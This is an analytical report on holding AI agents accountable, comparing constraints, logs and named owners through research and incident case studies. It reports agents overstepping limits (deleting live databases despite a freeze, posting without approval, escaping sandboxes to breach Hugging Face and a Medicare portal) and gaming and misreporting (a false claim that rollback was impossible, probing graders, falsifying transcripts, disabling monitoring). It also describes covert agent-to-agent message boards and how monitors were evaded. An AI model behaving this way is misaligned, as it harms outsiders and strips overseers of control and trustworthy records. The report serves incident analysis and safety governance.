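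A bank needs a licence, and its regulators can vet managers, demand documents and fine individuals. Much of this is missing outside finance. An ordinary online shop has no regulator with these powers over its head of customer service, so she will mostly answer to her employer. A bank also has a limited set of senior managers to name, whereas employees without technical training can now create agents by the thousand. A company could reasonably name an executive for each business area and a business owner for each consequential agent, and cover the other agents with default limits and automatic expiry.

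The regime also assumes that everyone knows which firm was involved, but if an agent comes from outside, the injured party may not know even that.

### When nobody knows who runs the agent

In February 2026, an agent using the name Crabby Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The proposal and the post were public, so Shambaugh had good records of what the agent had done. But the person who ran it was not publicly known, so there was nobody to question. Giessler uses the case to ask who is responsible for the consequences of autonomous actions, but here identifying the person who ran the agent was a problem before any philosophical question about blame arose.

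Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace such agents. Many agents use a model that runs on a vendor's computers, and the vendor's logs link each request to an account. The victim can see what the agent does but not the account, while the vendor can see the account but not what the agent does elsewhere. Chocron and colleagues connect the two with a canary, a distinctive signal in material that the agent will read:

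1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places the canary where the agent will read it and notes the time.
2. It asks model vendors to search their logs for a short period around that time.
3. Each vendor looks for the canary in the material that its customers' agents sent to the model.
4. The vendor identifies the matching accounts, and can warn or suspend them or give details to the authorities through a legal process.

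If the operator isn't trying to hide, the canary can be as simple as an unusual reference code. In the tests, a text search found every code that reached the model. Some codes did not reach it, because agents often summarise web pages before passing them on.

An operator who wants to hide can destroy a code by having software reword everything before the model reads it. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of features of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood, topic and way of speaking. Each feature is common, but a particular combination may be rare. The authority secretly chooses k features from a larger list, and the vendor reports a match if it detects at least m of them. The tests below used k = 5, with m = 3 for conversations and m = 4 for the other settings.

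| Setting | Marked sessions found, no evasion | After general rewording | After rewriting aimed at the known list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The method still works well after general rewording, but an operator who knows the full list of features can hide most conversations from it. Using nine features makes this harder. In a test, targeted rewriting then reduced detection only from 100% to 84.7%, and it also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which a scammer's agent would probably need. An operator could instead discard every message with enough suspicious features, but at one strict setting this discarded 84% of ordinary conversations.

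Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. If 2,000 unrelated conversations are active during the search period, a 1.5% error rate produces about 30 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter rule, requiring six of nine features, would produce about four wrong matches but find only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for investigators to check. The conversations they tested were also synthetic, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

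The protocol might have helped in the matplotlib case. Any passage can serve as a canary if it is long enough and unique within the search period, so Shambaugh's reply to the agent could have been enough. This would have worked only if the agent used a vendor's model and the vendor had kept its logs. The method can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computer. It also identifies only an account, which may be under a false name.

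The canary protocol requires less of ordinary users than the identity system that He and colleagues describe, because nobody has to register an agent in advance. But it starts only after someone suspects harm, and it depends on the cooperation of companies that may not want to expose their customers.

### What coding tools record about responsibility

A company usually knows the account, but it can still struggle to show whether anyone did the checking they were responsible for. Farrag and Saber studied this for four coding agents: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They compared the tools' documentation with seven providers' terms of service and related policies at nine points, from assigning a task to releasing the finished code. At each point they asked who could act, who did act, who had to check, who bore the consequences and what record remained.

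The terms generally make the user responsible, while the software records events such as approvals and merges (which add a change to the main code). Farrag and Saber found no record in the documents they collected showing that a user had done the checking the terms required. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review but not whether the review approved the change.

Cursor is the clearest example. Its terms make the user responsible for evaluating the suggestions they use, but its documentation describes a product that evaluates code changes against criteria the user set earlier and can approve them itself. Under ordinary contract law the user may well remain responsible after delegating the work, so the terms and the product don't necessarily contradict each other. But someone who later reads the approval can't tell whether a person or the software judged the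 code. This could easily become a moral crumple zone, with the user answering for a judgement that the provider's product made.

The four tools also differ in what they require before a merge. GitHub's agent can't merge its own changes, and another tool requires a person to step in when it runs in automatic mode. Cursor lets an agent approve changes below a chosen level of risk, and the fourth tool only advises people to check. Responsibility can differ even between customers of one provider. GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate the AI's output. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the three documents for large business customers that they searched, though other law may still impose one.

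These findings concern what companies publish, not what developers do. Claims that something is missing from a large set of documents are also easily refuted, and other readers refuted five of the study's eight original such claims. The problem also predates agents, because an approval has never shown how carefully the reviewer read the code. Agents make it worse because software can now produce the approval as well as the work.

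A record of approval should say whether a person or a program made the judgement. If a shop records a refund as "approved by customer service", that could mean that an employee read the customer's complaint or that a program applied a threshold the head of customer service chose a year ago. She may have to answer for the refund either way, but in the first case she would have to explain what the employee saw, and in the second why she chose that threshold and when she last checked it.

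## Which failures does each mechanism catch or miss?

An owner can explain why she chose an approval threshold a year ago, but her explanation won't recover money the agent has already sent to a fraudster. Each mechanism misses different failures, so an organisation choosing between them needs to know which failures to expect.

### Nine failures and three mechanisms

In the table below, "prevents" means that the mechanism stops the harm from happening, "reveals" means that it lets somebody find out about the failure, "repairs" means that it leads somebody to undo the harm or compensate for it, and "misses" means that it does none of these. The table assumes that the harness enforces the limits, somebody reads the log, and the owner has the time and authority to act. It treats each mechanism separately, although in practice an owner usually learns about a failure from a log or a complaint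 and often responds by adding a limit.

| Failure | Constraint | Record-keeping | Named ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden action | Prevents it, if the limit covers every route to the action | Reveals it, usually after the damage | Repairs it, if the owner can restore the data or pay; usually too slow to prevent it |
| A harmful but permitted action | Misses it, because the action passes every rule | Reveals it, if someone compares the result with the purpose | Repairs it, and prevents some cases if the owner tests the policy before launch |
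| Manipulation by hostile content | Prevents actions outside the limits; misses manipulation that uses permitted ones | Reveals it, if the log keeps what the agent read | Misses the attack, but can repair the loss |
| A misread instruction | Prevents the worst damage; misses errors within the allowed scope | Reveals it, if the log keeps the request beside the action | Repairs it, if the user can reach the owner |
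| Many small harms that add up | Misses them one at a time; prevents them only with a running total | Reveals them well, because totals show the pattern | Repairs them, and can stop them partway if the owner reviews totals |
| A duty left undone | Misses it, because there is no action to block | Reveals it, if someone compares the log with a list of what was due | Prevents some cases, because checking is somebody's job; repairs others late |
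| Harm to outsiders | Prevents only what the operator thought to forbid | Often misses it, because the log shows the action and not its effect on a stranger | Repairs it, if the outsider can find the owner |
| Failure spread across several agents | Misses it if each agent stays within its own limits | Reveals it, if the logs share identifiers; otherwise each log holds a fragment | Misses it if each owner answers for one agent only |
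| An agent nobody maintains | Prevents harm, if the credential expires automatically | Reveals the agent, if someone looks for old activity | Prevents it while the owner is in the job; misses it if she leaves without a successor |

These verdicts come from how the mechanisms work, not from measured success rates. Wang and colleagues collected incidents that help illustrate the details on which several of the verdicts depend.

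Limits work well against misread instructions when the task doesn't need the dangerous power. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. An agent that could only report prices would have given him a list. But an agent that tidies a desktop must be able to move or delete files, and one user reported that Anthropic's Claude Cowork removed a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs. For tasks like this, the best limit is to keep deletions reversible. Google's Antigravity agent reportedly erased an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

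Small harms are easier to see in totals than in single actions. A Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into price cuts and free stock until the business went broke. A rule could have set a minimum price, but a weekly profit figure would have shown the trend even if nobody had thought of that rule.

All three mechanisms protect outsiders poorly. One agent, exploring a gym's booking system for its user, removed another member from a waiting list and then reported that it could not restore the place. The agent's log might record the removal as a successful call. That member had no connection with the agent or its user, and may not have known whom to ask.

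Failures that are spread across several agents are hard to detect, partly because few organisations look for them. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a survey in which only 17% of organisations monitored interactions between agents.

### Replit's database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform where people create software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. According to SaaStr, the loss was 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles. Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes.

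The freeze was an instruction, and Replit's software had no way to enforce it. The app also used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, so an agent testing changes had access to the real records. An enforced limit would have prevented this forbidden action. The simplest would have been a credential that worked only on a development copy.

The deletion came to light quickly, but the agent's account of it was unreliable. The agent admitted running commands without permission, then told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. According to SaaStr, the agent lacked access to Replit's documentation about backups, which may explain the mistake. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. He later told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim in future. A list of backups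 kept independently of the agent would have let him check whether a rollback was possible.

Lemkin was supervising the agent, but he could not separate the databases. His public posts reached Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who had the authority to do so. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes within 72 hours, including separate databases, better rollback and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code. A customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer for a fix.

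According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to a development database, while the published app uses a separate one. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots that include connected databases as well as code. The separation protects live data by default, and the snapshots make some remaining mistakes reversible. Neither enforces a code freeze, and SaaStr complained that the planning mode didn't either.

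### The AWS outage and Amazon's Kiro

The December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is harder to classify because Amazon disputes the cause. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, linked it to the AI coding tool Kiro, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One source said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* says Kiro allegedly decided to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working in.

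Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. It said the same misconfigured role could have caused the problem with any developer tool or with a manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users change its settings. Amazon also said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. It denied the newspaper's claim of a second incident.

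Amazon's explanation supports restricting agents even if the company is right that Kiro was not at fault. A role without permission to delete the environment would have blocked the deletion whether Kiro or the engineer attempted it. Whether the AI or the user made the error matters for Kiro's reputation, but much less for choosing a remedy.

Amazon says it has since added mandatory peer review for production access. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' study, which describes Kiro bypassing an existing two-person sign-off. The earlier rule may not have covered this role, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it did. TechRadar reports that Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause and never published it. Amazon also describes a regular internal process for reviewing such errors. Its managers may therefore have been able to identify the failure from its records, while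 outsiders had to choose between anonymous sources and a company statement.

"User error" also doesn't specify who should answer for the outage. It could mean the engineer who used the role or whoever gave the role its permissions. If the permissions were broader than the engineer expected, the person who set them has more to explain. Holding only the engineer to account would risk creating the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

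### Meta's internal access incident

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, reported that the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and an employee followed it. For almost two hours, Meta employees could access company and user data they had no permission to see, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company said nobody had mishandled user data and it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

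The agent's only known unauthorised action was a forum post. Requiring approval for posts might have prevented the incident, but only if the engineer had noticed the error. The Verge points out that the engineer may have planned to post the answer anyway. It would have been better to restrict the later change that exposed the data. Requiring a second person to approve that change would have added a check regardless of who gave the advice.

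The agent's records alone would not have been enough either. They could show the question, the analysis and the post, but the harm came from what an employee did next in another system. Investigators needed records from both systems to connect the advice to the exposure.

Several people could answer for part of this incident. The engineer started the agent, somebody decided that it could post without approval, an employee acted on its advice, and somebody was responsible for the controls on the data. Meta's spokesperson emphasised the employee's role, saying that better knowledge or "other checks" would have avoided the problem, and noted that the agent was labelled as a bot. But if one person following bad advice can expose sensitive data to colleagues, the owner of the access controls has at least as much to explain as that employee, and more power to prevent a repeat.

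### What the Agent Incident Registry can show

Single cases do not show how common a failure is or how well a mechanism usually works. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They required each record to have a supporting source and a quotation establishing the event.

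The registry separates real harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. Of its 487 records, 110 concern attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, and 92 of those attacks caused real harm. Failures with no adversary account for 92 records, of which 87 caused harm. The remaining 285 are responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities or research demonstrations, and only five of them caused harm.

The failures without an adversary matter for the table because they include misread instructions and reckless actions, which tests that cover only attacks will miss. For instance, Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 tests in InjecAgent, a well-known security test set, involved an attacker's instruction. However, most of the 92 failures without an adversary do not involve language-model agents. Only 38 concern a generative AI system that acted itself, and 44 concern physical autonomous machines.

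The registry's most striking comparison is also easy to misread. Among generative systems that acted themselves, 8% of the records for approval-gated systems involved real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous ones. Someone could take this as proof that approval prompts prevent harm. The counts behind the percentages show why it isn't:

| How the event became public | Approval-gated: records with harm | Fully autonomous: records with harm |
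|---|---|---|
| Attack in the wild | 1 of 1 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure with no adversary | 1 of 1 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 0 of 13 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Nearly all the approval-gated records come from disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely cause harm in any type of system. Only two come from failures in the field, and both caused harm. More than half of the fully autonomous records come from the field, so the gap in harm mostly reflects how people found the problems. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the whole catalogue to give each group the same mix of sources, the share of records involving harm was 41% for approval-gated systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Those figures rest on only one or two approval-gated field failures of each kind, so they do not show that approval is useless.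 The registry also doesn't record how many agents of each type were in use or how many runs ended well.

The registry can't be used to measure how well controls worked. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources did not report what happened to any control, and none of the records lists what access the agent's tools had. People also seldom report a control that worked, because nothing went wrong. Kumar and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether limits, logs or owners reduce harm. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them an interest in how people see the problem, but their caution on this point works against that interest.

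### The same failures at low and high autonomy

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, coded their 695 incidents by what went wrong between people and the agent. They took the incidents from two public repositories and classified 453 as low autonomy, where the user is involved in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent takes the lead. They identified 12 kinds of failure:

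- During the work, users may not know what role the agent has, where its information came from or what it is doing. They may also be unable to control it, or it may go beyond what they asked.
- When something goes wrong, nobody may notice, there may be no time to intervene, an attempt to stop the agent may fail, or nobody may be able to repair the damage.
- Over time, the agent's behaviour may drift, its authority may spread beyond the original purpose, or users may come to depend on it too much.

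All 12 failures occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. For example, an unnoticed failure at low autonomy might be an invented quotation in a consultant's report. At high autonomy, an agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Reducing autonomy would give a person more chances to catch such an error, but they could still miss it.

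In 54 of the 60 cases where people saw a problem too late to prevent its effect, the agent had high autonomy. Constraints are especially valuable in such cases, because even the right person watching may not be able to stop the agent in time. A director of AI alignment at Meta saw an agent mass-deleting her email and repeatedly told it to stop, but she had to reach her computer to end the process. By then, it had deleted more than 200 messages.

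The finding that every failure occurs at both levels is weaker than it sounds, because the categories are broad and Wang and colleagues developed them from mostly low-autonomy incidents. They also assigned the same level of autonomy to agents whose user approves a plan beforehand and agents whose user sees only a summary afterwards, although the first user could prevent much more. Their counts cover publicised incidents, so they do not show how often each failure happens in use. Like the registry, the repositories seldom record whether a checkpoint existed or whether anyone could undo the action.

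### Why agents get past their limits

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examines the first failure in the table through 22 incidents, including several of OpenAI's from 2026, in which agents acted, or tried to act, outside the scope their operators had approved. In 20 of them, the environment allowed the action to take effect outside that scope. Nineteen involved an open route to the internet from a system that operators had meant to isolate. In 13, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help.

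In all seven incidents that involved several agents, the agents communicated through a channel that nobody had intended for that purpose, such as a dormant public wiki or a file-sharing site. Limits on each agent's ordinary tools might not have covered such a channel. An operator could have prevented some of this communication by closing outside connections when the task did not need them.

Bouke uses a simple model to separate the agent's behaviour from the strength of the barrier. On each attempt at a task, let a be the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b the chance that the environment lets it succeed. The chance of an escape on that attempt is

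e = a × b

If h is the total chance that the run ends on a given attempt, whether through success, a safe stop or an escape, and these chances stay constant, the chance of an escape within K attempts is

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose an agent has an impossible task and never gives up. It tries a forbidden route on 10% of attempts, and the barrier fails 20% of the time, so the chance of an escape on each attempt, e, is 2%. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one escape is about 64%. Halving the barrier's failure rate reduces this to about 39%. Keeping the original barrier but giving the agent a 10% chance on each attempt of stopping and handing the task to a person reduces it to about 17%.

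These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that it helps to let an agent flag a task for a human. Bouke cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, faced coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated in 54% of cases, but in 9% when it could flag the task. At work, somebody has to receive the flag and decide what to do. An owner can therefore help prevent a forbidden action, though she would be too slow to stop one already under way.

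The figure of 20 in 22 is not a failure rate for barriers, because people usually write an incident report after something got through, and these reports did not say how many attempts the environment had blocked. Two experiments that Bouke cites counted both attempts and successes. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the other, a model tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. Limits stopped many prohibited actions in both experiments, but the share they stopped depended heavily on the setting. Only one of the 22 incidents came from ordinary deployment, a production database deletion in July 2025 that matches the Replit incident. The rest came from tests, training or internal use, where agents may face stranger tasks than customers give them.

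### Catching a failure before, during or after a run

Automated auditors can check an agent's permissions before a run, monitor its actions as they happen, or read the finished trace. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 72 methods on these tasks, from simple rules to language models. It used 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs.

| When the auditor looks | Question | Measure | Simple baseline | Range of methods |
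|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Which permissions does the task not need? | F1 | 0.601 | 0.020–0.695 |
| During coding runs | Will this run fail? | ROC-AUC | 0.483 | 0.534–0.818 |
| During customer-service runs | Will this run fail? | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.541–0.645 |
| After coding runs | Did this run fail? | ROC-AUC | 0.483 | 0.319–0.850 |
| After customer-service runs | Did this run fail? | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.490–0.665 |
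| After failed multi-agent runs | Which step caused the failure? | Share correct at first guess | 0.119 | 0.048–0.452 |

F1 combines the share of flagged permissions that are unnecessary with the share of unnecessary permissions that the auditor flags. ROC-AUC is the chance that the auditor gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The permissions baseline flags every permission, while the other baselines guess at random.

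These scores don't show whether checking permissions works better than reading traces, because the questions, data, labels and measures all differ. The best score for finding unnecessary permissions is 0.695, but flagging every permission already scores 0.601. The best score for finding the faulty step is 0.452, compared with 0.119 for a random guess. Subtracting these baselines doesn't make the scores comparable.

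Scores within a stage can also be misleading. In one of the six sources of configurations, the permission the task needed always came first, so a rule that kept the first permission and flagged the rest scored perfectly without using their names. Among the coding runs, failed runs tended to be shorter. A flexible model given only the size of the run so far scored 0.794 a quarter of the way through, so a good early warning there may reflect little understanding of the agent's actions. A live monitor also couldn't identify the quarter mark, because a run's total length isn't known until it ends.

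Newer models improved little on the best result for finding the faulty step. Zhao and colleagues separately tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which named the faulty step in 45–50% of the failed runs.

A correct answer can also prevent more harm the earlier it comes. If the shop learns before a run that its agent can delete customer accounts, it can remove that permission and prevent the deletion. A correct warning halfway through can prevent only what the agent has not yet done, and only if a person or system can pause the run. Finding the faulty step afterwards can help the shop repair the damage and prevent a repeat, but the customer has already lost the account.

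## What do OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents show about the three mechanisms?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. More than six weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and a monitoring tool had raised an alert two weeks before the breach. The warnings came early enough to act on, so the question is whether people understood them and knew who could stop the agents.

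### The test and its missing safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and a smaller part came from the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents, but it could still use Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's network that supplies software packages.

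According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. That justifies removing the filters but not going without monitoring, which need not affect a model's score. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they did not run on these tests.

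Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. Bouke gives evidence that models cheat less when they can flag a task for a human, which suggests that an easy way to stop would have helped.

### May 26: an internal team sees disallowed internet access

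The first warning came during training on May 12, when an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, using the service as an improvised message board. By May 26, agents were also reaching the internet through Artifactory. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity around that time, but both continued until July.

A constraint could have ended the internet access at this point. If OpenAI had limited Artifactory to a fixed set of packages, agents could not have used it to reach outside websites, even if no one understood why they were trying to. But some researchers would have had to wait for packages they needed.

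Someone with authority over the training runs could also have paused them, which might have changed the model itself. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common during a run that contributed to the research model. By July, OpenAI was trying to contain a model that had already been rewarded for getting around obstacles.

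### June 27: an alert fires and the run continues

On June 26, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity the next day. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

Record-keeping worked well here, since responders learned within about a day which test was involved and roughly what the agents were doing. The failure came afterwards, in deciding what to do. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff gave this advice or who had the authority to reject it. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, complains that the company's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. The advice may have seemed sensible at the time because agents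 in a hacking test are supposed to attack software, though these agents were not supposed to attack the service that supplied their packages.

Stopping the run would not have been enough to protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it came from runs launched in July. It would have helped if OpenAI had used the pause to find out what the message board was for and how agents were getting out of the sandbox.

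### July 5–7: a partial fix and a restart

Heavy traffic from the agents made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4. The next day, responders found signs of an administrator-level intrusion and took the service offline. OpenAI then rebuilt it, blocked the known route to administrator access and removed a credential that many research runs had shared. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

The shared credential let agents from separate runs read and write in the same place, so they could exchange messages without exploiting any flaw. It also gave them a starting point for getting administrator access.

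Removing it did not stop the agents, which reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8 and had a new message board that afternoon. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that agents could write to the main board with only the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. Giving each agent its own credential would therefore have made the agents easier to identify, but would not have stopped them from communicating through the board. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from these sandboxes altogether.

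The leaders responsible for the response did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages. According to OpenAI, they did not even know the board existed, although one team had seen activity on it in May and responders had described it in June. Nobody had made sure that this information reached the people handling the intrusion.

Naming an owner could have made the most difference at the restart. OpenAI had shown on July 5 that it could stop the agents, but it restarted them before it understood what they had been doing. A person who had to justify resuming the tests could have asked what the agents had done with their access, and whether the fix closed every route to the internet or only the one responders had found.

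### July 11–19: the breach and its discovery

Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines. By this stage, if nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack, only a working barrier could have protected Hugging Face. An alert could still have limited the damage if somebody had acted on it within hours.

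Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate because OpenAI did not know for a week that its own agents were responsible.

The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, and gained administrator control of a group of research machines. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and announced its involvement the next day. It reported shutting down the research model and related models by July 23, but found one more version to shut down on July 29,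 which shows that an owner who can order a shutdown also needs a complete list of what is running.

### What the independent investigation could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They estimate that the transcripts cover the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

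Wijk and colleagues' findings support OpenAI's account of how the agents communicated and how the attack developed, but differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI mainly describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. A language model classified the agents' motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the results closely.

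The two accounts also seem to conflict on whether the records are reliable. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained false entries created by agents. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log from the one the investigators received. The false entries were small, obvious tests, but they show that agents can falsify even a transcript they do not write themselves.

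No agent alerted a human, so OpenAI could not rely on the agents to report one another. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, although many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task.

The investigation could not check the parts of OpenAI's account that matter most for accountability. Its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and remedies. It covered events from June 26 and concentrated on July 7 to 13, so it did not include the May warning. Wijk and colleagues also did not examine the decision of June 27. They took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 in computing credits and could redact non-public information. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that they might not have detected a misleading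 analysis.

In Bovens's terms, METR and Redwood could question OpenAI and publish a judgement, but only on topics the company had agreed to, and they could not impose consequences. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to have access to the models and their training data.

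### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI's changes involve all three mechanisms. Some are in place, while the company is still developing others.

| Change | Mechanism | Weakness in 2026 that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network limits for high-risk work | Constraint | One shared service gave agents a route to the internet |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Record-keeping | The existing monitors did not cover the ExploitGym runs |
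| A pause if responders cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Constraint and ownership | Staff let a run continue after tracing an alert to it |
| Clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | Ownership | Warnings did not reach the responsible leaders, and tests resumed after a partial fix |

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and didn't seem to disguise their reasoning. But OpenAI made its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, so a test on the same events will probably make them look better than they would on an unfamiliar kind of misconduct. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and the June 27 alert did reach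 people.

The 30-minute rule is designed to address that problem by making a pause the default, so responders no longer need to prove an agent is dangerous before stopping it. On June 27, responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so under a rule like this they would have been expected to pause the run. On July 19, a pause after half an hour would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. However, responders did not immediately connect that alert to ExploitGym, and they cannot pause a run they have not identified. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt tests by type, and to stop them automatically if nobody answers a page.

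The new rules on decision rights fill the most obvious gap, but they do not yet name an owner. OpenAI promises to specify which teams must take part and who decides on stopping, isolating and restarting systems. Its published plan does not identify a person or post that must answer if those decisions go wrong. OpenAI also wrote in its technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary released the same day it wrote that they "should have".

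OpenAI also found that agents became over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym when it added the harness and general instructions from its consumer product. The experiments were preliminary and do not separate the effect of the harness from that of the instructions. The company separately paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and was also concerned about the hacking ability of Astra, its next model.

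Monitoring also needs protection. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed further cases in October.

### The Medicare portal breach

On June 18, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records.

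OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident led it to review older training and test activity. It had kept enough information to identify what happened in June, but took nearly two months to find it. The monitoring OpenAI now requires might shorten such delays. A barrier on internet access could have prevented the breach, which came 23 days after the internal team saw other agents online without permission.

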